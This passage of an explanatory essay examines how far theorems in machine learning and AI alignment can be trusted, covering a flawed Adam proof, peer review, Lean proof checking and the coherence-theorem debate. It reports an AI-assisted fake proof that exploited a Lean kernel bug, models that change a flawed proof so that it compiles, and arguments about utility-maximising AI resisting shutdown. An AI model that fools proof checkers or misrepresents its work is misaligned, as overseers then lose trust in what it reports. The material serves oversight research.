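The experiments also seemed to support the theorem. Kingma and Ba tested Adam on a convex problem, classifying handwritten digits with logistic regression, and shrank the step size as the theorem requires. Adam did well, and they concluded that the experiments "confirm the analysis" for convex problems. But the theorem covers every sequence of convex losses, and a set of digits is very unlikely to contain the pattern on which it fails. The numerical searches behind the 9ε theorem were misleading in the same way.

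Later work explains much of the gap between the counterexamples and practice. In *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out that Reddi and colleagues choose the settings first and then build a problem on which Adam fails, whereas people who train networks tune the settings to a fixed problem. For a fixed class of problems, they prove that if β₂ is large enough and β₁ is less than √β₂, Adam gets close to a critical point, where the slope is zero. How close it gets depends on how much the gradients vary between batches. It gets all the way there if every batch's gradient is zero wherever the overall gradient is zero, which is plausible for a network large enough to fit all its training examples.

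Both theorems can be true, because any settings will fail on some problem even though every problem has settings that work. The new guarantee is also weaker in one respect, since a critical point need not be the minimum. Zhang and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ and found that Adam did well whenever β₂ was large. When both were small, the training loss was about 1.4 times as high on two standard image datasets, and the error was 70 times as high on a convex function chosen to be difficult.

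The repair that Reddi and colleagues proposed, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far, so √v/α cannot fall. Their proof that its average regret goes to zero passed review at ICLR. In April 2019, Tran and Le showed in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* that this proof was also faulty. The proof allows β₁ to decrease over time, and at one point it replaces a factor that depends on the current β₁ with a larger one that depends on the first β₁. The quantity it multiplies can be negative, and then the larger factor makes the product smaller. This is the same kind of mistake as the one AMSGrad was meant to fix. Tran and Le also found it in Kingma and Ba's proof and in three other papers.

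Reddi and colleagues posted a corrected proof twelve days later, and the result still held, with a larger constant. Tran and Le's correction also has a small error. One value is ten times too small in the numerical example they use to show that the quantity changes sign, but its sign is right, so the argument holds. Most people still use Adam, although AMSGrad has the better guarantee.

### Who checks alignment theorems

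People using Adam didn't need its convergence theorem, because they could see whether the training loss was falling. Someone relying on a theorem about how a very capable machine will behave may have no such check, so it matters more who reviews the proof.

The most thorough outside review of alignment theory took place in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a large funder, was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI was then working mainly on "agent foundations", the mathematics of idealised reasoning and decision-making. Open Philanthropy found this work unusually hard to evaluate, so it arranged reviews of five results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. The anonymous reviewers were four of the funder's technical advisers and eight outside experts.

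Open Philanthropy published some of the reviews as *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One of the three papers, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, is about reflection, roughly the ability of a formal logical system to reason about itself. It had already appeared in the proceedings of a conference on interactive theorem proving, whose referees were well placed to judge its logic. Open Philanthropy sent it to one more outside expert and two of its own advisers because it also needed to know whether the result would help make advanced AI safer.

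Open Philanthropy's overall verdict was unfavourable. It worried mainly that this line of research was unlikely to do much about the risks of AI and that progress on it had been modest. Neither worry was that a theorem was false. Open Philanthropy still gave MIRI $500,000, citing other considerations, while stating "strong reservations" about the research.

Nate Soares replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). He called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts respond to such papers, and he attached a statement of MIRI's research methods that his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had written before the reviews came in. MIRI's staff also objected that Open Philanthropy had left out one submitted paper that was written for an academic audience. This is a fair complaint about the verdict on progress, but it is a weaker reply to the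 worry about relevance, since a paper can be easy for academics to read and still have little to do with real AI systems.

A review on this scale takes a lot of work, and few alignment papers get one. Most theoretical work on alignment appears on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post results and comment on one another's. Its founders thought a forum could review work faster and more comprehensively than a conference or journal, and sometimes it does. Harwood and Gillen refuted the 9ε theorem in about eight weeks, far less time than the Adam theorem lasted, and the 2023 review of natural abstraction went deeper than most referees' reports.

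But a post on a problem that nobody else is working on may get no close reading. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, the founders of a planned journal say that the forum's feedback is extremely uneven and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. They add that experts get little credit for such reviewing because universities treat it as informal. They do not think workshops solve the problem, because workshops filter poorly for quality and do not give authors a formal publication.

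*An alignment journal coming soon* describes a planned journal for foundational alignment research that would pay reviewers, publish their names, automate some of the work and have reviewers write a summary of each paper. The summaries seem especially useful for theorems, because an author's abstract tends to give the conclusion without the assumptions, and a reviewer has less reason to leave them out. Pay and credit might also attract people willing to spend as long on a proof as Harwood and Gillen did.

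### How often published papers contain errors

Until recently nobody could say how common mistakes like the one in Adam's proof were, because checking thousands of papers by hand would take too long. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or contradictory numbers, and a second tried to filter out false alarms.

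The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Of the flagged mistakes, 54% were in mathematics or formulas. This category includes harmless typos in equations as well as invalid proofs, so the figure doesn't show how many papers contain a false theorem. The checker separately marked mistakes that might change a result or mislead a reader, and found at least one in 24% of the ICLR papers, 31% of the NeurIPS papers and 36% of the TMLR papers.

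To measure false alarms, Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 flags in a random sample of 60 papers that had at least one serious flag. They confirmed 263, so about 17% were wrong. To measure missed mistakes, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them, and two thirds of the mathematical ones. If both rates held for the whole sample, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and because the people judging the flags had built the checker.

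One confirmed example is a wrong step in the proof of a theorem from a 2021 ICLR paper on neural networks for graphs. The theorem was that two different graphs always get different summaries. The proof assumed that if two summaries match, the graphs must have the same end nodes with the same features. But the summary is computed from an unordered collection of features, so a match shows only that the collections are equal, not which node each feature belongs to. Like the step in the Adam proof, this step is easy to accept on a quick reading.

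The rate seems to be rising. The average number of mistakes flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices might explain some of this, but the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. Referees also have more to read. Submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026.

Language models could take over some of the checking, but they vary enormously in how many errors they find. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and gave them to twelve AI reviewers. With a one-sentence prompt to write a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 74% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 2%. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 76% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics and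 91% in machine learning. A small open model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews found almost none of the planted errors of any kind. It may have been too small, or ordinary reviews may contain little line-by-line checking for a model to learn from.

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on clean copies of the papers. Most systems had a false-positive rate below 10%, but mathematical objections were the main source of false alarms, so an author who receives one still has to work through it. The planted mathematical errors were local, such as a flipped sign or a missing normalisation. The error in the Adam proof was an unstated assumption about a quantity over the whole course of training, so these detection rates may overstate how well the systems would catch such a mistake.

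### What a checklist can and cannot do

Some conferences try to prevent errors by asking authors about their work. NeurIPS requires a checklist with every submission. In one item, authors state whether the paper gives the full set of assumptions and a complete and correct proof for each theoretical result, answering yes, no or not applicable with a short justification. Under the guidelines, they should state or reference every assumption in the theorem itself, cite the results the proof relies on, and include a sketch in the main text if the full proof is in an appendix.

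This is useful because it puts the assumptions where a reader will see them and may remind an author of a missing one. But an author who answers "yes" is only reporting what they believe. Kingma and Ba could have answered yes in good faith, since their theorem lists its assumptions and the appendix has a full proof. They left out the assumption that √v/α never falls because they had not noticed they were making it. An author who knows about a gap will usually repair it before submitting, so the errors that remain are mostly ones the author cannot see, and only another reader or a program can check for them.

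The checklist also has no question about whether the theorem supports the paper's headline. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI agent needs three separate safety checks: whether its plan follows instructions and policy, whether it is certified for its surroundings, and whether its movements are physically safe. The information for each check arrives at a different time, and they conclude that "No single guardrail can certify all three."

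Their formal proposition is more modest than the title. It states that a design with fewer than three stages must either fail one of the requirements or "implicitly reconstruct the three-stage structure within a single component". The proposition therefore allows a single guardrail that passes all three checks, since it would count as a hidden three-stage design, but a referee who checked only the assumptions and the proof would have no reason to object to the title. The observation about timing is still a sensible guide for designers.

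## Computer-checked proofs: what a Lean check does and does not establish

A proof assistant would have caught the error in the Adam paper. In Lean, Kingma and Ba would have had to prove that √v/α never decreases before using it, which is impossible because the claim is false. Mathematicians now use proof assistants to check proofs far too long for any referee. In November 2026, they needed about a day to establish that a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct.

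### How Lean works

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, you first define a number n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. You then state the theorem that for all m and n, if both are even, so is m + n. For the proof, you take a k with m = k + k and an l with n = l + l, and give k + l as the number that makes m + n even. You then need to show that (k + k) + (l + l) equals (k + l) + (k + l), which follows from rules of addition already in Lean's library.

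People rarely write out every step of a longer proof. They use tactics, commands such as "simplify" that search for the steps and assemble them into a complete proof. Tactics are complicated programs and may contain bugs, but a bug in a tactic can't by itself make a false theorem pass, because a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the finished proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes the kernel as the small trusted component that has to check every proof before it counts. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

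The kernel's rules come with three standard axioms, one of which treats two statements that imply each other as equal. Anyone can add more axioms to a file, including the theorem they want to prove, or leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder. Lean tracks both, and a single command lists every axiom and gap that a theorem depends on.

Most projects also build on Mathlib, a library of about 2.5 million lines that Lean's users maintain and experts review. It defines standard objects, such as prime numbers and continuous functions, and includes thousands of theorems about them.

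### Four criteria and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof as a Lean library. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

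They applied four criteria from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which the mathematician Kevin Buzzard posted on the Xena blog eight days before the proof appeared.

| Criterion | What it rules out | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|
| The Lean statement matches the theorem people have in mind | A correct proof of something else | Experts in Lean and number theory |
| The code compiles | Missing files and steps that don't go through | Dozens of people on their own machines |
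| The code proves that very statement | A lookalike statement or a redefined term | Two comparison programs |
| The proof is valid | Kernel bugs and malicious code | The official kernel and several independent checkers |

The statement was the easy part here, because Mathlib already contained it. In Mathlib's version, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because zeta has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives zeta an artificial one. Specialists had vetted details of this kind.

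Compiling means running Lean over the whole library, which takes a powerful computer if the library is large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the code compiled and produced the same raw proof file. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms.

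A library of 17 million lines could still define its own zeta function under the usual name, and nobody could read it all to check. Volunteers therefore wrote a short file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis, leaving the proof blank. Two programs then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library is exactly the one in the short file. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends one of these programs, comparator, for any proof that might be malicious, including all unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

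The last criterion guards against faults in Lean itself. Lean code can run other programs while it compiles, so volunteers exported the raw proof as 62 gigabytes of inert data and gave it to separate checkers. The checker nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted the proof after 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it after just over three. Sutherland noted that older versions of two checkers had stopped without accepting or rejecting the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. A newer version of con-leche did.

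Claude found the Riemann proof and wrote most of con-leche's code under Breitner's supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with a version of Claude. Someone worried that an AI system might hide an error would want a check that doesn't rely on that system. The proof had such checks, because people wrote nanoda and the official kernel, and anyone with a large enough computer could run them.

### Why a person has to read the statement

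Buzzard's post includes a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false, though the error is easy to miss. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The code still compiles because a false statement can be well-formed.

Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon find this mistake. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone corrects the error by requiring a, b and c to be positive, but also types "n is at most 2" next to "n is at least 3". No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is vacuous and has a one-line proof. The file would then contain a theorem labelled as Fermat's with a valid proof, and every checker would accept it. The Lean Language Reference explains that a successful check confirms the proof of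 whatever statement is in the file, but not that the statement is the one the author intended.

*Lean Atlas* (2026) uses the term "semantic hallucination" for AI-written Lean code that passes the checker but does not match the original mathematics. It offers a tool that narrows down which parts of a project a person still has to read.

Sometimes even the narrowed-down part is long. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem says that every one of them either belongs to a known infinite family or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Axiom's statement of the theorem takes only a few lines, but the file containing it imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those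 lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, including those of all the sporadic groups.

When Buzzard wrote about this on Xena, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thought that by far the strongest evidence for the statement being right was that Axiom's code proved it. A proof does catch many errors in the statement. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group by mistake, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could have no valid proof. But a proof would not catch a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally admitted every simple group with an even number of elements, the theorem would still be true and much easier to prove. Someone has to read the 5,600 lines to rule out such an error.

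A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

A reader also has to find out which theorem the Lean code covers. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and Lean code accompanied 290 of the results. For about 38 of those, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, without restrictions. Its Lean code covers only a corollary, which Buzzard considers an impressive achievement in its own right. OpenAI never said that the code covered more, and Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that OpenAI's catalogue of formalisations lists their review status as unchecked.

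OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Lean's kernel reliably catches this kind of error, but only in the parts of a proof that somebody has translated into Lean. A paper can therefore have valid Lean code for a lemma and a wrong sign in its main proof.

### Bugs in the kernel

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about a simple rule for whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it even though it was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. A meaningless expression there could make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Three days after Kumar published the disproof, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short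 proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

More worryingly, the disproof had also passed a week-old copy of nanoda. That copy had an unrelated bug that made it accept the expression the official kernel never checked. The nanoda bug had already been reported and fixed, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the model had seen the bug report. Two independent checkers are still much safer than one, since a false proof needs a different bug in each, but this case shows that a capable model may be able to find both.

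An OpenAI researcher also used a cybersecurity model to search the kernel and found several more programming mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, since fixed, in stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof in that version, so the other checkers served a real purpose.

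Breitner concluded that Lean needed a checker with a proof of its own correctness, and con-leche is the result. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning it can be interpreted as a collection of true claims about sets. So con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless set theory itself contains one. The official kernel has checked this proof.

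The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, but not in the compiler used to build it. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A false proof would now have to get past both checkers, whose unrelated compilers are very unlikely to share a bug. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. With these checkers in place, a false theorem is probably the least likely way for a Lean project to mislead anyone, much less likely than a true theorem that differs from the advertised one.

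### A valid Lean proof of a doubtful written one

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down after a finite time. OpenAI's agents found that the equations can. According to the company, as quoted by the software developer Willison, the agents reached the result after about 88 hours, and the model GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to produce and check a Lean version. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster had posted about the progress he and Alpöge had made. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lean plays a major role in their project too, and Buckmaster said they had Lean-verified proofs.

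OpenAI published a written proof along with the Lean one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof doesn't show that the written one is correct. Their example is the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a deliberately wrong proof of this, which factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 this product is −1, whereas the polynomial is 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument as a Lean proof, and it returned a valid one that uses the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone told only that "the proof compiles in Lean" would think the original argument was correct.

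This happens because a model translating a written proof drafts a Lean version with the original as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. This procedure doesn't reward staying close to the original, and if the original is wrong, the model can only succeed by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar departures in the Navier–Stokes project. At one point, the written proof bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than the result has. The closest Lean theorem uses five more, so its bound is weaker. At another point, the Lean version bounds the effect of pressure with a different expression and a different argument. These differences don't affect the final Lean theorem, because the Lean proof is complete without the written lemmas. But a mathematician who builds on the paper's stronger bound is relying on a result that Lean has not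 checked.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they argue that OpenAI's written proof needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Translating the Lean proof back into English would not remove the need for review, because someone would have to check that the translation is faithful. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns the worst case. But in their own case, GPT-6 Astra took only a little over three minutes to point out each of the two mismatches, although confirming them by hand was slow and delicate.

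In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven mathematicians with long experience of formalisation say they have little doubt that the Navier–Stokes solution is correct. Their confidence comes from the Lean check, since they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. They also say that many of the written and formal versions in OpenAI's later release diverge, some of them significantly. But they worry more about whether formal code is useful than about whether it matches the written version. For example, when a company used AI to formalise results on the densest packing of spheres, the team already working on them tried to clean up the generated code and found it better to discard it and start again.

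For a theorem about AI safety, a readable argument can also show which assumption the conclusion depends on most, and whether the conclusion would still roughly hold if that assumption were slightly false. Lean offers a partial substitute. If you delete an assumption and the proof still compiles, the theorem never needed it. But this test can't show what happens to the conclusion when a needed assumption is only approximately true.

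### What Lean could do for alignment theorems

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, argues for using Lean to oversee AI systems that produce arguments faster than people can read them. Lean's kernel checks the generated proof, so people need to check only "the statement, the definitions, and the assumptions". Miranda grants that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof, but considers checking the translation of a claim into Lean far less work than checking a proof.

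A Lean check would have helped with most of the errors in the earlier cases. Lean would have rejected both the misprinted formula in the off-switch paper and the Taylor expansion in the 9ε proof, which would have spared Harwood and Gillen their long search for the flaw.

Few of the concepts alignment researchers use are in Mathlib, an obstacle Alpöge did not face. A forum contributor called lunatic at large found game theory almost completely absent from it and urged people to start formalising the statements they want AI models to prove. A Lean version of the off-switch theorem would need its own definitions of the players, their beliefs and their payoffs, and any of these could be wrong. The argument that reassured Buzzard about finite simple groups is also weaker here. Group theorists already knew what the classification should say, so a mistake in formalising it would probably have made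 it unprovable. With a new theorem about AI, nobody knows in advance what is true, and if a model proves a slightly different statement from the intended one, there is no sign of the error.

Lorell published the new proof about natural latents in Lean alone, so there was no written proof for it to diverge from, but readers still had to trust his formal statement of the conjecture. One reader, who had already formalised the conjecture independently and without AI, derived his own version from Lorell's with a little connecting code and ran the result through comparator. This makes a mistake in the definitions much less likely, because both people would have had to make it. The contributors who improved the constant could check one another's proofs without having to follow them, and they have since brought it below 7, again with a proof in Lean.

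Another contributor extended the theorem to more than two observables, read through the formal statements and definitions, and said he was happy with them. He then noticed that he had proved something weaker than he intended. He had wanted a latent that one can work out from any single observable, but his theorem covered latents that one can work out from all the observables but one. These conditions are the same for two observables but differ for three or more, since two thermometers together may determine a latent that neither determines alone. Every step of the proof was valid, but the mistake was in a definition he had read and approved. He later proved both versions.

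Researchers at Google DeepMind had earlier formalised a theorem about debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue before a judge with limited time. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called it a "fairly simple theorem" and the underlying paper a baby step. The theorem assumes that the final answer is stable, meaning roughly that it changes only slightly when the individual judgements it relies on change slightly. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* requires this stability only around the actual set of judgements, whereas the original paper requires it around every possible set, so the Lean theorem is slightly stronger. The Lean version covers less in other respects, because it leaves out how much memory the participants need and measures their time only by the number of questions they put to the source of judgements.

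Lean can't check whether real questions are stable in this sense. The condition enters the file as an assumption, and the kernel checks only what follows from it. Similarly, a Lean version of the off-switch theorem would contain a line stating that the human approves an action exactly when it is good for her. A reviewer would see that line at once, which is an advantage over a paper that mentions the assumption in passing, but the kernel would accept it without any evidence about people. Kang and Kim make the same point about proofs that a program is safe, which they say move some of the risk elsewhere instead of removing all of it. Engineers who verify software for real use have faced this problem for decades.

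With little extra work, authors can guard against assumptions that nothing could satisfy by adding a second theorem that constructs one example meeting all of them, which Lean will also check. For the off-switch game, the example could be a robot with two possible values for U and a human who never errs. This would show that the theorem is not vacuous, but it would be no evidence that a real robot meets the assumptions.

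Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit, is investing heavily in automation and expects theoretical work to be easier to automate well. If it is right, reviewers will soon have to judge many formal proofs about AI.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that anyone whose choices between gambles meet certain conditions acts as if maximising the average value of some utility function. The theorem dates from the 1940s, and its correctness was not in question. The paper presents the proof as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment, with "machine-checked guarantees", but it introduces the alignment part through definitions, one component of which is labelled "The AI avoids catastrophic outcomes". If a definition requires a system to avoid catastrophe, Lean will correctly confirm that every system meeting the definition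 does so. To learn anything about an actual AI system, someone would have to show that it meets the definition, which is the original problem of making it safe.

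## Coherence theorems: a dispute over what true theorems imply

Since about 2007, AI safety researchers have used the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and several related results to argue that any sufficiently advanced AI will maximise expected utility. An agent does this if it gives every outcome a number, averages the numbers over the possible results of each action, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. Nobody doubts the theorems. Researchers disagree about whether they support the argument, which has two premises:

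1. An agent that doesn't behave like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.

If both are true, advanced AI will behave like an expected-utility maximiser. People who make this argument usually add that such a system would gather resources and resist being switched off. That is a further claim, with its own theorems.

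The usual illustration of the first premise is a money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. If it has an apple, it will pay a little to swap it for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and a little more to get the apple back, so it ends up with the same apple and less money.

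### What the theorems prove

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences between lotteries, which are mixtures of outcomes with known probabilities. An agent's preferences rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Having no preference between two careers, even after one becomes slightly better paid |
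| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | The fruit preferences above |
| Independence | If X is better than Y, a chance of X is better than the same chance of Y, with the same result otherwise | Preferring Paris to Rome, but a 50% chance of Rome to a 50% chance of Paris, with a week at home otherwise |
| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | Refusing any risk of death, however small, to win $2 instead of $1 |

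The theorem needs complete preferences to assign utilities. Suppose Paris is the best outcome, with utility 1, and home is the worst, with utility 0. Rome's utility is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between Rome for certain and a lottery that gives Paris with probability p and home otherwise. If the agent's preferences are incomplete, there may be no such p. The agent might prefer the lottery when p is above 0.8 and Rome when p is below 0.6, but neither prefer either option nor be indifferent when p is in between.

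Dominated strategies do not appear in the theorem, or in Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. If those break the rules of probability, someone can offer the agent a set of bets that it will accept and that are certain to lose it money overall.

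The complete class theorem comes closest to the first premise. It covers policies, which specify what to do after each possible observation. A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

### Preferences with gaps

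In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that none of these theorems states the first premise. Proving that premise would require deriving completeness from the avoidance of dominated strategies, but the theorems either assume completeness or don't concern preferences at all. A money pump might provide the derivation, but it would have to work against incomplete preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money pumps for all four axioms in 2022, but those for the three axioms other than completeness assume that completeness holds.

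Thornley argues that completeness is not a trivial assumption, even though an agent offered two options has to do something, because an agent can lack a preference in two ways. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't change that. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and completeness rules such gaps out.

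The money pump against gaps works as follows. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and may accept an offer to swap A for B, then another to swap B for A−. If it accepts both, it has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

But the agent's preferences don't require it to accept both swaps. Thornley suggests a rule under which the agent never chooses an option that is worse than one it turned down earlier. Having given up A, the agent refuses A− and keeps the album. By its own standards it loses nothing by refusing, since it never preferred A− to B.

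The rule could cause trouble if it forced the agent to act against a preference, for example by making it take C when it preferred D. Thornley shows that this can't happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later. The rule would forbid D only if D were worse than some A that the agent had turned down. C is worse than D, so C would also be worse than A. Both options would then be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

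### Replies to Thornley

In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem. If an agent had no preference between two goods, he said, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and he didn't expect the agent to object. Money pumps would then establish completeness and transitivity, and the complete class theorem would complete the proof. Thornley answered that his own rule blocks those swaps, and that the fruit example rules out only circular preferences, which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

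Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete agent that was incoherent but not dominated, and compared Thornley's case to pointing at a rock, which escapes the theorem by having no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock is a bad example of incompleteness, because one can describe it as indifferent between everything. Another commenter described an agent that prefers one bundle of apples and bananas to another only if the first has more of one fruit and at least as many of the other. If this agent swaps two apples and a banana for three bananas, it might then accept one apple and one banana, which is worse than what it started with. Thornley's rule prevents that second trade.

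Critics noted that the rule replaces one assumption with several others, about memory, foresight and planning. The foresight assumption seems the most doubtful for a system working in the open world, because such a system seldom knows what offers are coming. Thornley answers that a loss due to ignorance doesn't show that the agent's preferences are defective. This is a fair point about rationality, but a developer who keeps seeing an agent lose money might retrain it anyway.

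Some commenters thought the dispute was only about the term "coherence theorem". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a short proof that if an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences can't be circular. He saw no reason not to call this a coherence theorem, and he argued that an English description of a theorem can't list every assumption. Thornley was happy to let others use the term as they liked, though he had collected many quotations that used it his way. He said the first premise was still false, and Shah agreed with him about what the theorems prove. The omitted assumption, completeness, seems worth naming here because a reader who doubts the conclusion would want to question it first.

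Later in 2023 Sami Petersen turned Thornley's idea into a formal rule for choosing, and proved that an agent that can foresee its options can follow this rule and avoid dominated outcomes without losing its gaps. Thornley has since proposed using gaps for safety. If an AI system had no preference between being switched off early and late, and a small reward for either didn't change this, it would have no reason to give anything up to influence the timing.

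Uncertainty poses a harder problem for gaps. Take an agent that acts for Soares's two traders, Alice and Bob, and prefers a change only when it is good for both. Each of their deals costs one trader $1 and gains the other $3, so the agent has a gap between accepting and refusing it. Suppose a coin toss decides which deal is on offer. If the agent always refuses, both traders get nothing. If it commits in advance to accepting whichever deal comes up, each gains $1 on average. Both traders do better when the agent acts as if their dollars were interchangeable, as a utility maximiser might. Wentworth and Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with gaps have a reason to make commitments like this, which gradually remove the gaps. This is a better argument for completeness than the egg and the album, though it is unclear how far the process would go in a real system.

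### Utility over whole histories

Shah had raised a different objection in 2018. Even if every advanced AI does maximise expected utility, this may not tell us how it will behave. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 whenever the robot does what it would in fact do after the exact history of the world so far, and 0 otherwise. (The function must also assign 0 forever after the first deviation, because otherwise the robot might gain utility by deviating once to survive longer.) The same construction works for any behaviour, so if outcomes can be whole histories, the claim that an AI maximises some utility function is vacuous.

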